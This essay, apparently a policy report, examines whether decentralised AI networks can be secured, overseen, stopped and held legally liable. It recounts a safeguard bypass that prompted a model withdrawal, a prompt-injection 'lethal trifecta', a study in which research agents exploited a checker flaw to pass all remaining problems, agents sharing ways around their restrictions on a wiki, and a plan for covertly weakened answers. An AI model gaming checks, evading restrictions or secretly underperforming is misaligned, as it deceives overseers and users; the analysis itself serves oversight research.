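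The network would store these combined patterns only as secret shares on many nodes. When a question came up, a group of nodes would compute the next step together and reveal only that step, which might be to consult a certain source, merge two conclusions or refuse the task. Everything else would run on ordinary computers at normal speed. More dangerous questions would require larger groups. A harmless question might need no group, while one that touched on biology and chemistry might need trusted nodes from both fields and the approval of a governing body.

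Goertzel's aim can be written as

Fork(B, t) < θ < Cap.

Cap is the whole network's capability on dangerous tasks, and θ is the level at which a separate system could contribute to a catastrophe. Fork(B, t) is the best an adversary could achieve on those tasks with whatever they could copy, rebuild or imitate on a budget B within a time t. Cap can be as high as the owners like, as long as Fork(B, t) stays below θ.

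The proposal has no experimental results. Goertzel describes the accompanying paper as a first attempt and has only begun to work out the mathematics. He also has a stake in the idea, since the system would run on ASI:Chain, a blockchain that his organisation, SingularityNET, is building.

Goertzel acknowledges that secret sharing doesn't stop someone from watching the network for a long time and training an imitation on what it does. He would limit the number of queries and make the controller depend on information that keeps changing, such as each node's current reputation. Imitation is also a danger for UPMs. Long and colleagues cite researchers who copied translation models from the models' outputs, and others who stole one layer of a commercial language model through ordinary queries.

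The cryptography also does not prevent an authorised group from requesting something harmful. Someone who controls enough fake identities could form an authorised group alone, so the scheme needs a reliable way to tell owners apart, which permissionless networks generally lack. A single debugging log that records the controller in readable form would defeat the protection. Early on, the network has little shared experience to protect, so a copy would be almost as good as the original.

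The log problem may be worse than Goertzel suggests. He wants ordinary computers to do most of the statistical work of finding patterns, because doing it on secret shares would be slow. But if a computer finds a valuable pattern before anyone splits that pattern into shares, the computer's owner can keep a copy.

### Is the whole much stronger than any part?

Goertzel's condition depends on a theory of intelligence, because it requires that a thief who takes everything except the controller and spends the whole budget replacing it still ends up with a much weaker system. UPMs don't depend on any such theory, because one stage of a model is useless by construction.

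Some evidence suggests that a network can do more than its members. FlexOlmo's combined model, for example, clearly beat its public part. But removing its news module hardly affected its performance on unrelated tasks. If Hyperon is similar, a stolen part would keep most of its skill in its own subject. That could be enough for a criminal who only wants to break into computers.

Fork also can't be lower than the capability of the best open-weight models, because an adversary can download them for free. Once an open model passes the danger level, the condition fails for every network, no matter how well it protects its own controller.

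Goertzel argues that there are many ways to be smart. If several methods of reasoning work almost equally well, the designers can pick one that is hard to steal and lose very little ability. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the methods that work best include one that is hard to steal. A thinner protected layer takes fewer resources to run, but it also leaves less for a thief to rebuild, and the thief can use the same trial and error that the network used.

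Researchers could test this on a small scale by giving a team a copy of a working network without its controller, letting the team train a replacement on a fixed budget, and comparing the replacement with the original controller on difficult tasks. A large gap that persisted as the budget grew would be good evidence for Goertzel's premise.

### Losing the right to leave

If either method worked, it would solve a good part of the builder's problem. The owners could replace the model with one trained without the false report, and nobody would still have the old version. They would still have to deal with the databases and stored replies that contain the report.

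With secret sharing, the threshold determines how many owners are needed to use the secret and how many can block its use. Suppose 1,000 owners hold one share each and a quorum of 600 is needed to run or change the system. Any 401 owners can stop it by refusing to take part, or end it permanently by destroying their shares. Lowering the threshold to 300 makes the system harder to stop, since 701 owners would have to refuse, but it also lets any 300 reconstruct the secret and keep it for themselves.

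UPMs have no such vote built in. If ten nodes hold each stage, the owners of the ten nodes holding any one stage could disable the whole model by deleting their copies, and the others would have to retrain the missing layers. Backups would prevent this, but backups of different stages work together only if they were made at about the same time. Anyone who collected a matching set would have the full copy that the method is supposed to rule out. Long and colleagues also concede that UPMs prevent people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together.

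This collective control also prevents owners from leaving with a copy of the system unless enough of them agree. When Ethereum split, by contrast, the losing side kept a working network, and Covenant AI could leave Bittensor because its model was open. In the example with a threshold of 600, 599 owners who objected to a decision couldn't take a copy with them if they left, even though they were a majority. Giving smaller groups the right to fork wouldn't solve this, because it would also let groups of that size steal the system.

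Pluralis Research's *A Third Path* defines open source by whether anyone can take part, innovate and build on other people's work. If nobody can extract the model, anyone can still take part, but they can innovate and build on it only through the network and on the network's terms. People who object could train another model if the code and data stay public, but very few could afford to.

The quorum would also be a central authority that could raise prices, exclude users or change how the model answers, much as a company can. Its members might be hard to identify. Goertzel wants "everyone's thing to be more powerful than anyone's thing", but if shares are distributed according to wealth, as stake is on Bittensor, a few dozen people could form the quorum.

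The owners could restore some freedom to leave by agreeing in advance to publish each version of the model after, say, two years. Dissenters could then take a copy with them, although it would be out of date. The published versions would include the one that accused the builder of fraud, so anyone who preferred it could use it.

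## Can a distributed AI be monitored, corrected or stopped?

If owners can leave with old versions of a model, some people will run versions that nobody else oversees. Oversight has four tasks: seeing what the system does, tracing a bad outcome to the component that caused it, correcting the fault everywhere, and stopping the system if necessary. A company that hosts its own model can attempt all four by itself. In a network, tracing needs the cooperation of every owner along one route, correcting needs that of every owner whose node has the fault, and stopping needs that of every owner whose node could continue the work.

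### What one operator can do and a network can't

A central operator can record every request and look for patterns across customers. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. In a distributed AI, each owner sees only the requests that reach their own component. A criminal could split a job into ten harmless-looking questions and send each to a different owner, and no owner would have reason to be suspicious. Owners could pool their records to catch this, but whoever kept the pool could then read everyone's conversations.

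Tracing where an answer came from is harder still. If a single company's AI had told the man that his builder was a convicted fraudster, its engineers could look up the database entry, the summary and the final reply in their own logs. In a network, an investigator has to ask each owner in turn where the material came from, and can't get past the first one who kept no record. If nine in ten owners keep usable records and an answer passed through six components, the investigator can trace it all the way back only 53% of the time.

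### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The fullest example of central correction and stopping began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos was for selected organisations working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably tell users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that both models were unavailable within hours.

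The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with the classifier in place for every user. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, so some users probably preferred the old version, but they had no way to keep it.

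A system that can be stopped quickly may be stopped without good reason. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that officials did not publicly disclose a specific threat. The order also assumed that giving someone access to a hosted model counts as an export, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not affect.

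The government has since influenced other releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) reports that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group in late June at the government's request, and that officials approved a broad launch in July. The government's framework for such cases is officially voluntary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) points out that the framework was still secret in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Officials can run such a system informally because only a few companies make the leading American models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models.

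### Whom the same order could reach

The June order worked because one company could carry it out. The table shows what a similar order from one government could do under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who could receive the order | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's service, on one site or many | The company | The whole service | Other companies' models |
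| Open weights run by users | The developer, download sites and cloud companies | New downloads and hosted services where those firms comply | Every copy that people have saved |
| Model in training by many owners | The coordinator, if there is one, and owners in the country | The run, if it depends on the coordinator | A permissionless run, with fewer nodes |
| Trained model split into stages | Owners in the country | The whole model, if the order removes every copy of one stage | Otherwise, the whole model, perhaps more slowly |
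| Network of specialist components | Owners, routers and interfaces in the country | Their components and the traffic through them | Components abroad and direct connections between them |

The order would mostly come too late for open weights, because developers cannot recall a released model (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. American law limits even those options. Thorlin finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

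With a split model, a great deal depends on how many nodes the order reaches. Suppose that the model has seven stages and ten nodes hold each one. If the order switches off each node with probability r, the chance that some stage loses all ten copies is

1 − (1 − r^10)^7.

Removing half the nodes stops the model less than 1% of the time. Removing 80% stops it 55% of the time, and removing 90% stops it 95% of the time. A government with half the nodes on its territory would therefore be very unlikely to stop the model alone, but several governments together might. They would have to act at the same time, because otherwise the remaining owners could copy the surviving stages onto new nodes.

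Lawmakers who want a reliable off switch have so far written rules for large companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require operators to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and refusing could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. It would not cover a thousand unconnected owners who each earned $1 million, even though their combined earnings would be twice the threshold.

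The bill also applies only to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. At typical rental prices, the computation used to develop Covenant-72B would cost roughly $1 million. Officials could revise both definitions every year to cover smaller operators, but they would still have to find each owner and deliver the order.

### Why safe components don't make a safe whole

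Even if every owner tests their component and finds it harmless, the components could do harm together. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, discusses a combination that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted web pages, and the ability to send messages. An agent with all three might read a web page containing hidden instructions, follow them, and send the user's private files to a thief.

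Giving each ability to a different component doesn't automatically remove the danger. For example, one component might read web pages, another look up the user's files, and a third send email. None of them could steal the files alone. But if the first includes the hidden instructions in its summary, and the others carry out requests from other components without checking them, the files still go to the thief. Testing each component separately would have found nothing wrong, because each did its ordinary job.

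Components can also drift into harmful cooperation. Tomašev and colleagues, who expect general ability to emerge from networks of agents, cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high. The programs did this by reacting to the market, without communicating, so an inspector who read all of their messages would find no agreement to break up.

### A hundred agents and 71 problems

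Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* shows how quickly one component's misconduct can spread. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, 71 mathematics problems ranging from simple to unsolved. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it. A program checked each submission and added those that passed to a library that every agent could read. The agents could also report problems to the organisers, but nobody was monitoring the reports.

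Clark recounts that the agents started at 11:18 and had correctly solved 37 problems by 12:15, when one of them found a flaw in the checking program. Its submission went into the library, where the other agents could see how it worked. Over the next 27 minutes, the group used the flaw to pass the check on all 34 remaining problems.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine used the exploit readily, and five hesitated at first and then joined in, because cheating took a fraction of the effort and each problem disappeared from the list once someone had submitted an accepted answer. Another 24 refused to cheat and objected by warning other agents, filing bug reports and proposing repairs, and one of them stopped working in protest. The remaining 62 never noticed the exploit.

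The objectors outnumbered the cheats, but they could not remove a fraudulent proof, challenge it formally or penalise its author. A vote might not have helped either, because although the agents favouring honesty would have won by 24 to 14, those 38 votes would have fallen short of a quorum of half the group. The researchers recommend graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, similar to those Elinor Ostrom found in communities that managed shared resources well.

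This experiment doesn't show how agents with different owners would behave, because every agent belonged to one company and ran the same model. Competing owners might spread an exploit faster, since they would earn money from it, or more slowly, since they would have no reason to share it. The experiment does show that copies of one model can behave very differently in the same situation. Its operator could have stopped everything immediately, but nobody was watching.

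### Layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose placing agents in a controlled market with four layers of protection. The first is the design of the market, including who may enter and what agents must pay for. The second is a set of safety standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way for authorised people to interrupt it. The third is human overseers and monitoring programs that look for problems while the market is running. The fourth is laws, insurance and international agreements.

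Such layers give much less protection if a single failure can disable them all. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and they fail independently, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if a shared weakness, such as a corrupt administrator of the register they all rely on, disables every layer at once 1% of the time, about one event in 100 gets through. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, and warn that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture some of the central enforcement machinery their plan needs.

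One proposed measure is a circuit breaker, which slows or pauses the market when activity looks abnormal. A sudden jump in agents' success rates could trigger it. In the DeepMind experiment, the agents solved about 0.65 problems a minute before the exploit and 1.26 after. A breaker set to trip when the rate doubled would narrowly have failed to trip. A threshold of 1.5 times the earlier rate would probably have stopped the exploit, but also some legitimate bursts of progress. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret, because agents may learn to stay just below a known limit, but secrecy would be difficult in an open-source protocol that anyone can read.

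A circuit breaker works only if whoever runs the market cooperates, and interruption works only if every agent obeys a stop signal and passes it on to any agents it has delegated work to. Owners who refuse could lose access to the market. This is a serious penalty if most customers are there, but agents that can find customers elsewhere may leave. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures remain undeveloped, and they report no trial of the four layers together.

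*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from who is able to act. Its framework, funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three levels of shared governance. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules but cannot control one another's agents. Open environments have no central authority, so protection depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

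A hospital network could be federated, while a permissionless network like Mahoney's would be open. The difference matters most when the AI has to be stopped. Hospitals could sign a contract requiring each to switch off its component within an hour of a warning. They could hold drills to see how many comply, and expel members that repeatedly fail. A permissionless network could publish the same request but would have no contract to enforce.

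Reid and colleagues based the framework on existing research and conversations with industry, and did not test whether its controls work. They also excluded cases in which people break rules they have accepted. Such cases may well be the most common failures in a network of owners with conflicting interests.

### Components with limited abilities

Hyland and colleagues would make each component less capable. One might write code without internet access, and another might search the web but be unable to send messages. Records would show what each component received and returned. If something went wrong, the owners could replace one component without shutting down the rest.

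This reduces general ability somewhat for a given amount of computing power, and it works poorly for some jobs. Hyland and colleagues cite evidence that groups of agents do better when work divides into parallel parts, while a single agent may be better at long chains of reasoning that need the whole context. The component that assigns the work must also have limits. Otherwise, it could gather all the information and tools, and the network would again depend on one powerful AI.

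Limits on permissions are much easier to enforce than limits on skill. An owner can refuse to give a component a network connection, but a component built on a general language model may still be able to do many things its owner never intended. Every owner, and anyone who connects components, has to accept the limits. If some owners refuse, their unrestricted components may get the most work because they can do more. Hyland and colleagues support their case mainly with comparisons to firms, markets and living organisms. They propose a research programme and do not claim that limited components are better for every purpose.

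### Bonds, reputations and signed logs

A network could make carelessness expensive. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an owner deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds misconduct. If cheating on one job gains an owner G, and the overseer catches it with probability p, the bond B deters an owner who cares only about money when

p × B > G.

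Suppose a database owner saves two cents by not checking an accusation, and the overseer catches one unchecked accusation in 10,000. The bond then has to exceed $200. A bond of that size would be affordable, but it might fall far short of compensating the builder for lost work.

Reputation costs less to set up, because owners with good records already have future income to lose. It is weaker against owners who plan to leave or can start again under a new key. Both methods work only if customers and routers require them. Otherwise, careful owners will lose business to cheaper ones.

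Ethereum provides some evidence that bonds can work. It takes part of the stake of any validator that signs two conflicting versions of the record. This works well because the two signatures are proof that any computer can check. But deciding whether a database was careless about a builder takes judgement, so the network would have to trust the overseer, and the owners would have to agree on who chooses the overseer.

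Signed logs make judgements like this easier. Each entry in a log includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1),

where H is a function that gives a completely different result if anyone changes a single letter. An owner who alters an old entry changes every later fingerprint, which anyone with an earlier copy of the latest fingerprint will notice. But the owner can still leave an event out or record something false. Components could therefore exchange signed receipts for each message, so that the agent in the builder's case could prove what the language model had sent it. If some owners refuse to issue receipts, others can at least treat their answers as untraceable.

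Public logs have exposed misconduct in website security. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and public logs record the certificates they issue. In 2015 Google used these logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Browsers such as Chrome now reject most certificates that are missing from the logs, so nearly all authorities take part. This enforcement depends on a few browser makers, which are themselves control points.

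### How slowly owners install fixes

Owners who want to cooperate may still be slow. In April 2014 developers announced a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a program that many websites used for encryption, and released a fix the same day. The flaw let outsiders read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Researchers led by Zakir Durumeric scanned the million most popular websites and found that 11% of those that used encryption were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, and about 3% were almost two months later.

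Direct warnings led more server operators to install the fix. The researchers emailed some operators of vulnerable servers, and a little over a week later about 40% of those operators had installed it, compared with 27% of a group the researchers had not yet warned.

Blockchain networks are a closer comparison for a distributed AI, since volunteers and small firms run many of their nodes. In 2019 the German company Security Research Labs found that about a third of the Ethereum nodes it examined lacked a fix for a flaw that let outsiders crash them, even though the developers had urged owners to update.

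Delay in installing a fix can do serious harm. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, and demanded payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

If an AI network patched a fault as quickly as the websites patched Heartbleed, 3% of its components would still have the fault after two months. A person who used one component at random would seldom encounter it, but an attacker who tried 100 would find at least one faulty component 95% of the time. Slow patching is therefore a much bigger problem for misuse than for ordinary errors.

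AI fixes may spread more slowly than these figures suggest. Installing the Heartbleed fix didn't make a website less useful, but a safety classifier like Anthropic's blocks some harmless requests, so an owner who installs it may lose customers to one who doesn't. An owner who has fine-tuned a model also has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version before switching to it.

Automatic updates would be faster. Bittensor's nodes already load new rules without waiting for their owners, but the holders of three keys approve those rules. A network could have several independent groups sign each update and let owners postpone everything except urgent security fixes. Somebody would still have to decide which fixes were urgent, and any group able to update every node could also spread a mistake to all of them.

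### What many observers can catch

A network of owners has one advantage in the first of the four tasks. If each of 100 independent observers has a 5% chance of noticing a fault, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will notice it. A single operator may miss the fault or have reasons to keep quiet about it.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan for Fable to give less effective help with developing leading language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. People knew about the plan only because Anthropic had mentioned it in a technical document. Users would have struggled to detect the restriction from the answers, since a deliberately weak answer looks much like an ordinary bad one. Researchers with the weights could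 have run controlled comparisons to look for it.

Outsiders can also find what an operator has not disclosed. Clark describes how researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed only to read the web, but they had found a way to post and were sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers say that OpenAI learned of this at the time and that the posting nearly stopped a day later. The company publicly acknowledged the incident only after the researchers found the posts.

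In *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, Ben Goertzel concludes from the June withdrawal of Fable that nobody can effectively lock down advanced AI and that only open, decentralised safety will last. He is right that withdrawing Fable didn't remove the ability that worried officials, because other models had it too. But the withdrawal stopped Fable within hours, and the repaired version reached every user at once. To support his conclusion, Goertzel would need an example of a decentralised network that had repaired a dangerous fault comparably well.

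The number of observers also matters less if they can't act. In the DeepMind experiment, two dozen agents noticed the cheating but changed nothing. In the wiki case, one company could apparently end the posting within a day of learning about it. Outside observers can help without owning any part of a system, provided they can test it and publish what they find. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable's safeguards without controlling the model, and Anthropic now invites others to report such flaws. A network of owners could recruit just as many observers, but each owner would have to read the reports and decide whether to act.

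## Who is legally responsible for an AI that nobody runs as a whole?

An owner who ignores reports of a fault risks little unless a court or regulator can make someone pay for the harm. Laws that could do this assign duties to a particular party, such as the provider of a model, the controller of personal data or the manufacturer of a product. Hu and Rong describe two ways decentralised AI can defeat such laws. In what they call an accountability gap, the authorities can't identify anyone responsible. In an incapacitation gap, they can find and punish someone, but that person has no power to change or stop the system.

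Both gaps matter to the builder who was described as a convicted fraudster in the network's output. She may need one defendant who can pay compensation and another who can correct the report because they control a component that repeats it.

### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the provider of a model that many people build together is usually the group's coordinator, but may be the group itself. Covenant AI would almost certainly be the provider of Covenant-72B, because it organised the training and released the model, even though many other participants supplied computing. If a training run had no coordinator and its contributors had no organisation,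 it is unclear whom a regulator would contact.

As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B is above that threshold and Pluralis-8B is below it, though a smaller model can qualify if it handles a wide enough range of tasks. Providers must document the model, inform developers who build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risks, and its provider must also test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A permissionless network would struggle to protect its model from theft because it gives the weights to strangers.

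Providers of open-source models below the higher threshold don't have to supply the documentation, but they must still deal with copyright and publish the summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must make the weights public and let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A network that splits its weights so that nobody can copy them, as Pluralis Research proposes, would not qualify. A network that offers its model only through its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements would not qualify either. Owners who want to earn money from a joint model will therefore often lose the exemption.

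Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If ten owners modify a model one after another, each using a fifth of the original computation, together they use twice as much as the first developer, but none exceeds a third. The Commission could still decide that one of the changes was significant, since the test is only indicative.

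These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that this amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

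Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand information and corrections, ask a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials require access to a model's weights and to the machines that host it. A company can grant this access, but the coordinator of a model split among strangers may not have the weights or any right to access the machines.

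Even if the provider cooperated, the Act would do little for the builder. A question about a roofer is not a high-risk use, and the Act gives her no claim for compensation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces an online complaint tool, but the tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems built into very large platforms. National authorities supervise most others, probably including an agent that a small owner built on someone else's model.

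### Controllers under data protection law

The builder has a better claim under the GDPR, which gives her the right to erasure. The GDPR's duties fall mainly on controllers, the parties who decide why and how to process personal data, and a network can have thousands of them. The database owner who chose to collect court reports is a controller. The agent's owner, who chose to combine them into an answer about a named person, very likely is too. The model's owner may be a controller or only a processor, who handles data on someone else's instructions. Owners who run a node at home can't rely on the GDPR's exemption for household activities if the node answers strangers' questions.

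The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly. In 2018 it held that a company with a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for data about the page's visitors, even though the company never saw the data. In 2024 it held that IAB Europe, an advertising association, could be a joint controller because it set binding rules for how its members recorded people's consent. The developers of an AI protocol could be in a similar position if they impose rules, for their own purposes, on how nodes handle personal data. But the court also held that the association was not automatically responsible for what others later did with the data. Someone who only publishes code would be harder to treat as a controller.

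The court's *Russmedia* decision of December 2025 resembles the builder's case. An anonymous user of a Romanian marketplace posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as a sex worker. The marketplace removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace was a controller and should have checked for such sensitive data before publishing the advertisement. It also required protection against copying. Operators of interfaces that publish answers about named people might face similar duties, though an AI's private reply to one user differs from a public advertisement.

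Controllers who are responsible for the same unlawful processing can each be liable for all of the damage. Suppose the builder lost €30,000 and three owners were equally to blame, one of them anonymous. She can recover the full €30,000 from the two she has found, instead of the €20,000 she would recover if each owed only a third. Those two would then have to pursue the anonymous owner for that owner's share, which gives identifiable owners a strong reason not to work with anonymous ones. However, a court might treat the three steps as separate operations, with each owner liable only for their own.

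The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), lawmakers were still negotiating them when the AI Act's amendments took effect.

### Producers under product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. Courts can presume part of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

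Under the directive, a distributor also becomes liable if nobody in the EU higher up the supply chain can be identified, unless it names its own supplier or one of the responsible companies within a month of being asked. The operator of an interface that sold answers from anonymous components might therefore be liable for them, if a court regarded it as a distributor.

However, the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not lost business or a damaged reputation. A family could claim if a faulty component made their boiler explode, but the builder could not claim for the roofing job she lost. The directive also exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI.

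### When a network is a partnership

American courts have already had to decide who is responsible for DAOs, organisations whose members vote with tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. The platform's founders had transferred it from a company to token holders, partly hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. Because the DAO had no office, the CFTC delivered the court papers through a chat box on the website and a post in the members' forum.

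The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this method and found the DAO to be an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued without having registered as a company. Nobody appeared in its defence. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading, according to the CFTC (2023). The order also required firms that hosted the DAO's website or registered its domain name to take the site down. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) reports the CFTC's view that the decision set a precedent. But a default judgment is weak evidence of how a court would rule in a properly defended case, even though the judge had read four outside briefs. The penalty applied to the DAO, not to individual token holders.

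Claims against individuals have relied on partnership law. Under California law, people who carry on a business together for profit can form a general partnership without intending to, and each partner is personally liable for its debts. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that another California court had already said that token holders in Ooki's predecessor could be partners.

A larger case concerns Lido DAO, which helps people earn income by staking ether. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that an investor named Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued both the DAO and several investment firms. In November 2024 the judge let most of the case proceed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), he found it plausible that Paradigm,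 Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly were partners, because the complaint alleged they had taken a meaningful part in running the DAO. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege that it had. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not settle whether Lido was a partnership.

The Daily Hodl (2024) quotes Miles Jennings, an adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, who called the decision a "huge blow" and warned that even posting in a forum might now make someone liable. He is right that the ruling left unclear how much involvement creates liability, though his employer was a defendant and the claims that survived concerned large investors, not people who had written a few posts. The ruling also gives token holders, few of whom vote already, another reason not to, since passive investors appear safer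 than active ones.

The legal risk to an AI network's owners depends on how much they share. Contributors who train one model and divide its income look much like partners, while libraries that run separate components, charge nothing and share only a protocol do not. Bittensor's largest validators and the holders of its three upgrade keys would be more obvious targets than a miner who only sells computing.

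Owners can reduce their personal risk by registering an organisation. Since July 2024, Wyoming has recognised decentralised non-profit associations with at least 100 members. Such an association can own property and be sued, and its members are generally not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. The builder could then sue the association, but it might have no money to pay damages.

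### Software that nobody can alter

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool people's cryptocurrency and pay it out again, so that outsiders can't easily tell who sent money to whom. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change its central programs. Two years later the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money.

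In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning programs that nobody can alter or keep others from using. The relevant law let the Treasury block property, and the court reasoned that such programs are not anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling concerned only the unalterable programs and interpreted one sanctions law, so it gives no general immunity to software without an owner.

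It didn't protect the developers from prosecution either. As Hu and Rong recount, a Dutch court sentenced co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, while the programs kept processing payments. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

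Hu and Rong treat Tornado Cash as a clear case of an incapacitation gap, because punishing the developers had no effect on the code. But they also cite research showing that the sanctions sharply reduced its use, because other businesses complied with them. Authorities can therefore limit the harm a system does even when they cannot change it.

An AI would also be harder than Tornado Cash to put beyond anyone's reach. Tornado Cash needs very little computing, and Ethereum's nodes run it along with other programs, but a large model needs expensive chips that somebody has to pay for. Hu and Rong's most extreme example is Spore.fun, whose AI agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents. They run in sealed areas of hardware that the machine's owner can't inspect. The owner can still unplug the machine, but the agents may then rent another, so authorities would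 have to look for the firms that rent out such machines or exchange the tokens for ordinary money.

Hu and Rong discuss a proposal to give AI agents a legal identity by placing each group in a company with human owners. They object that the owners might take the blame for a system they can't stop. This objection is serious if the aim is to stop the agents, but much less so if the aim is to compensate victims, because a company can hold insurance against harm it cannot prevent.

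### Rules based on computing power

Some rules apply before a model causes any harm, such as the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the proposed monitoring of large computing sites. Kryś and colleagues examine how training a model across many places affects such rules, and distinguish two cases that policymakers often confuse.

In the first case, one company trains a model at several of its own sites. The company is still easy to identify, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think it is also fairly easy to monitor. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a leading model, however many sites they spread it across, and the cables between the sites are hard to hide.

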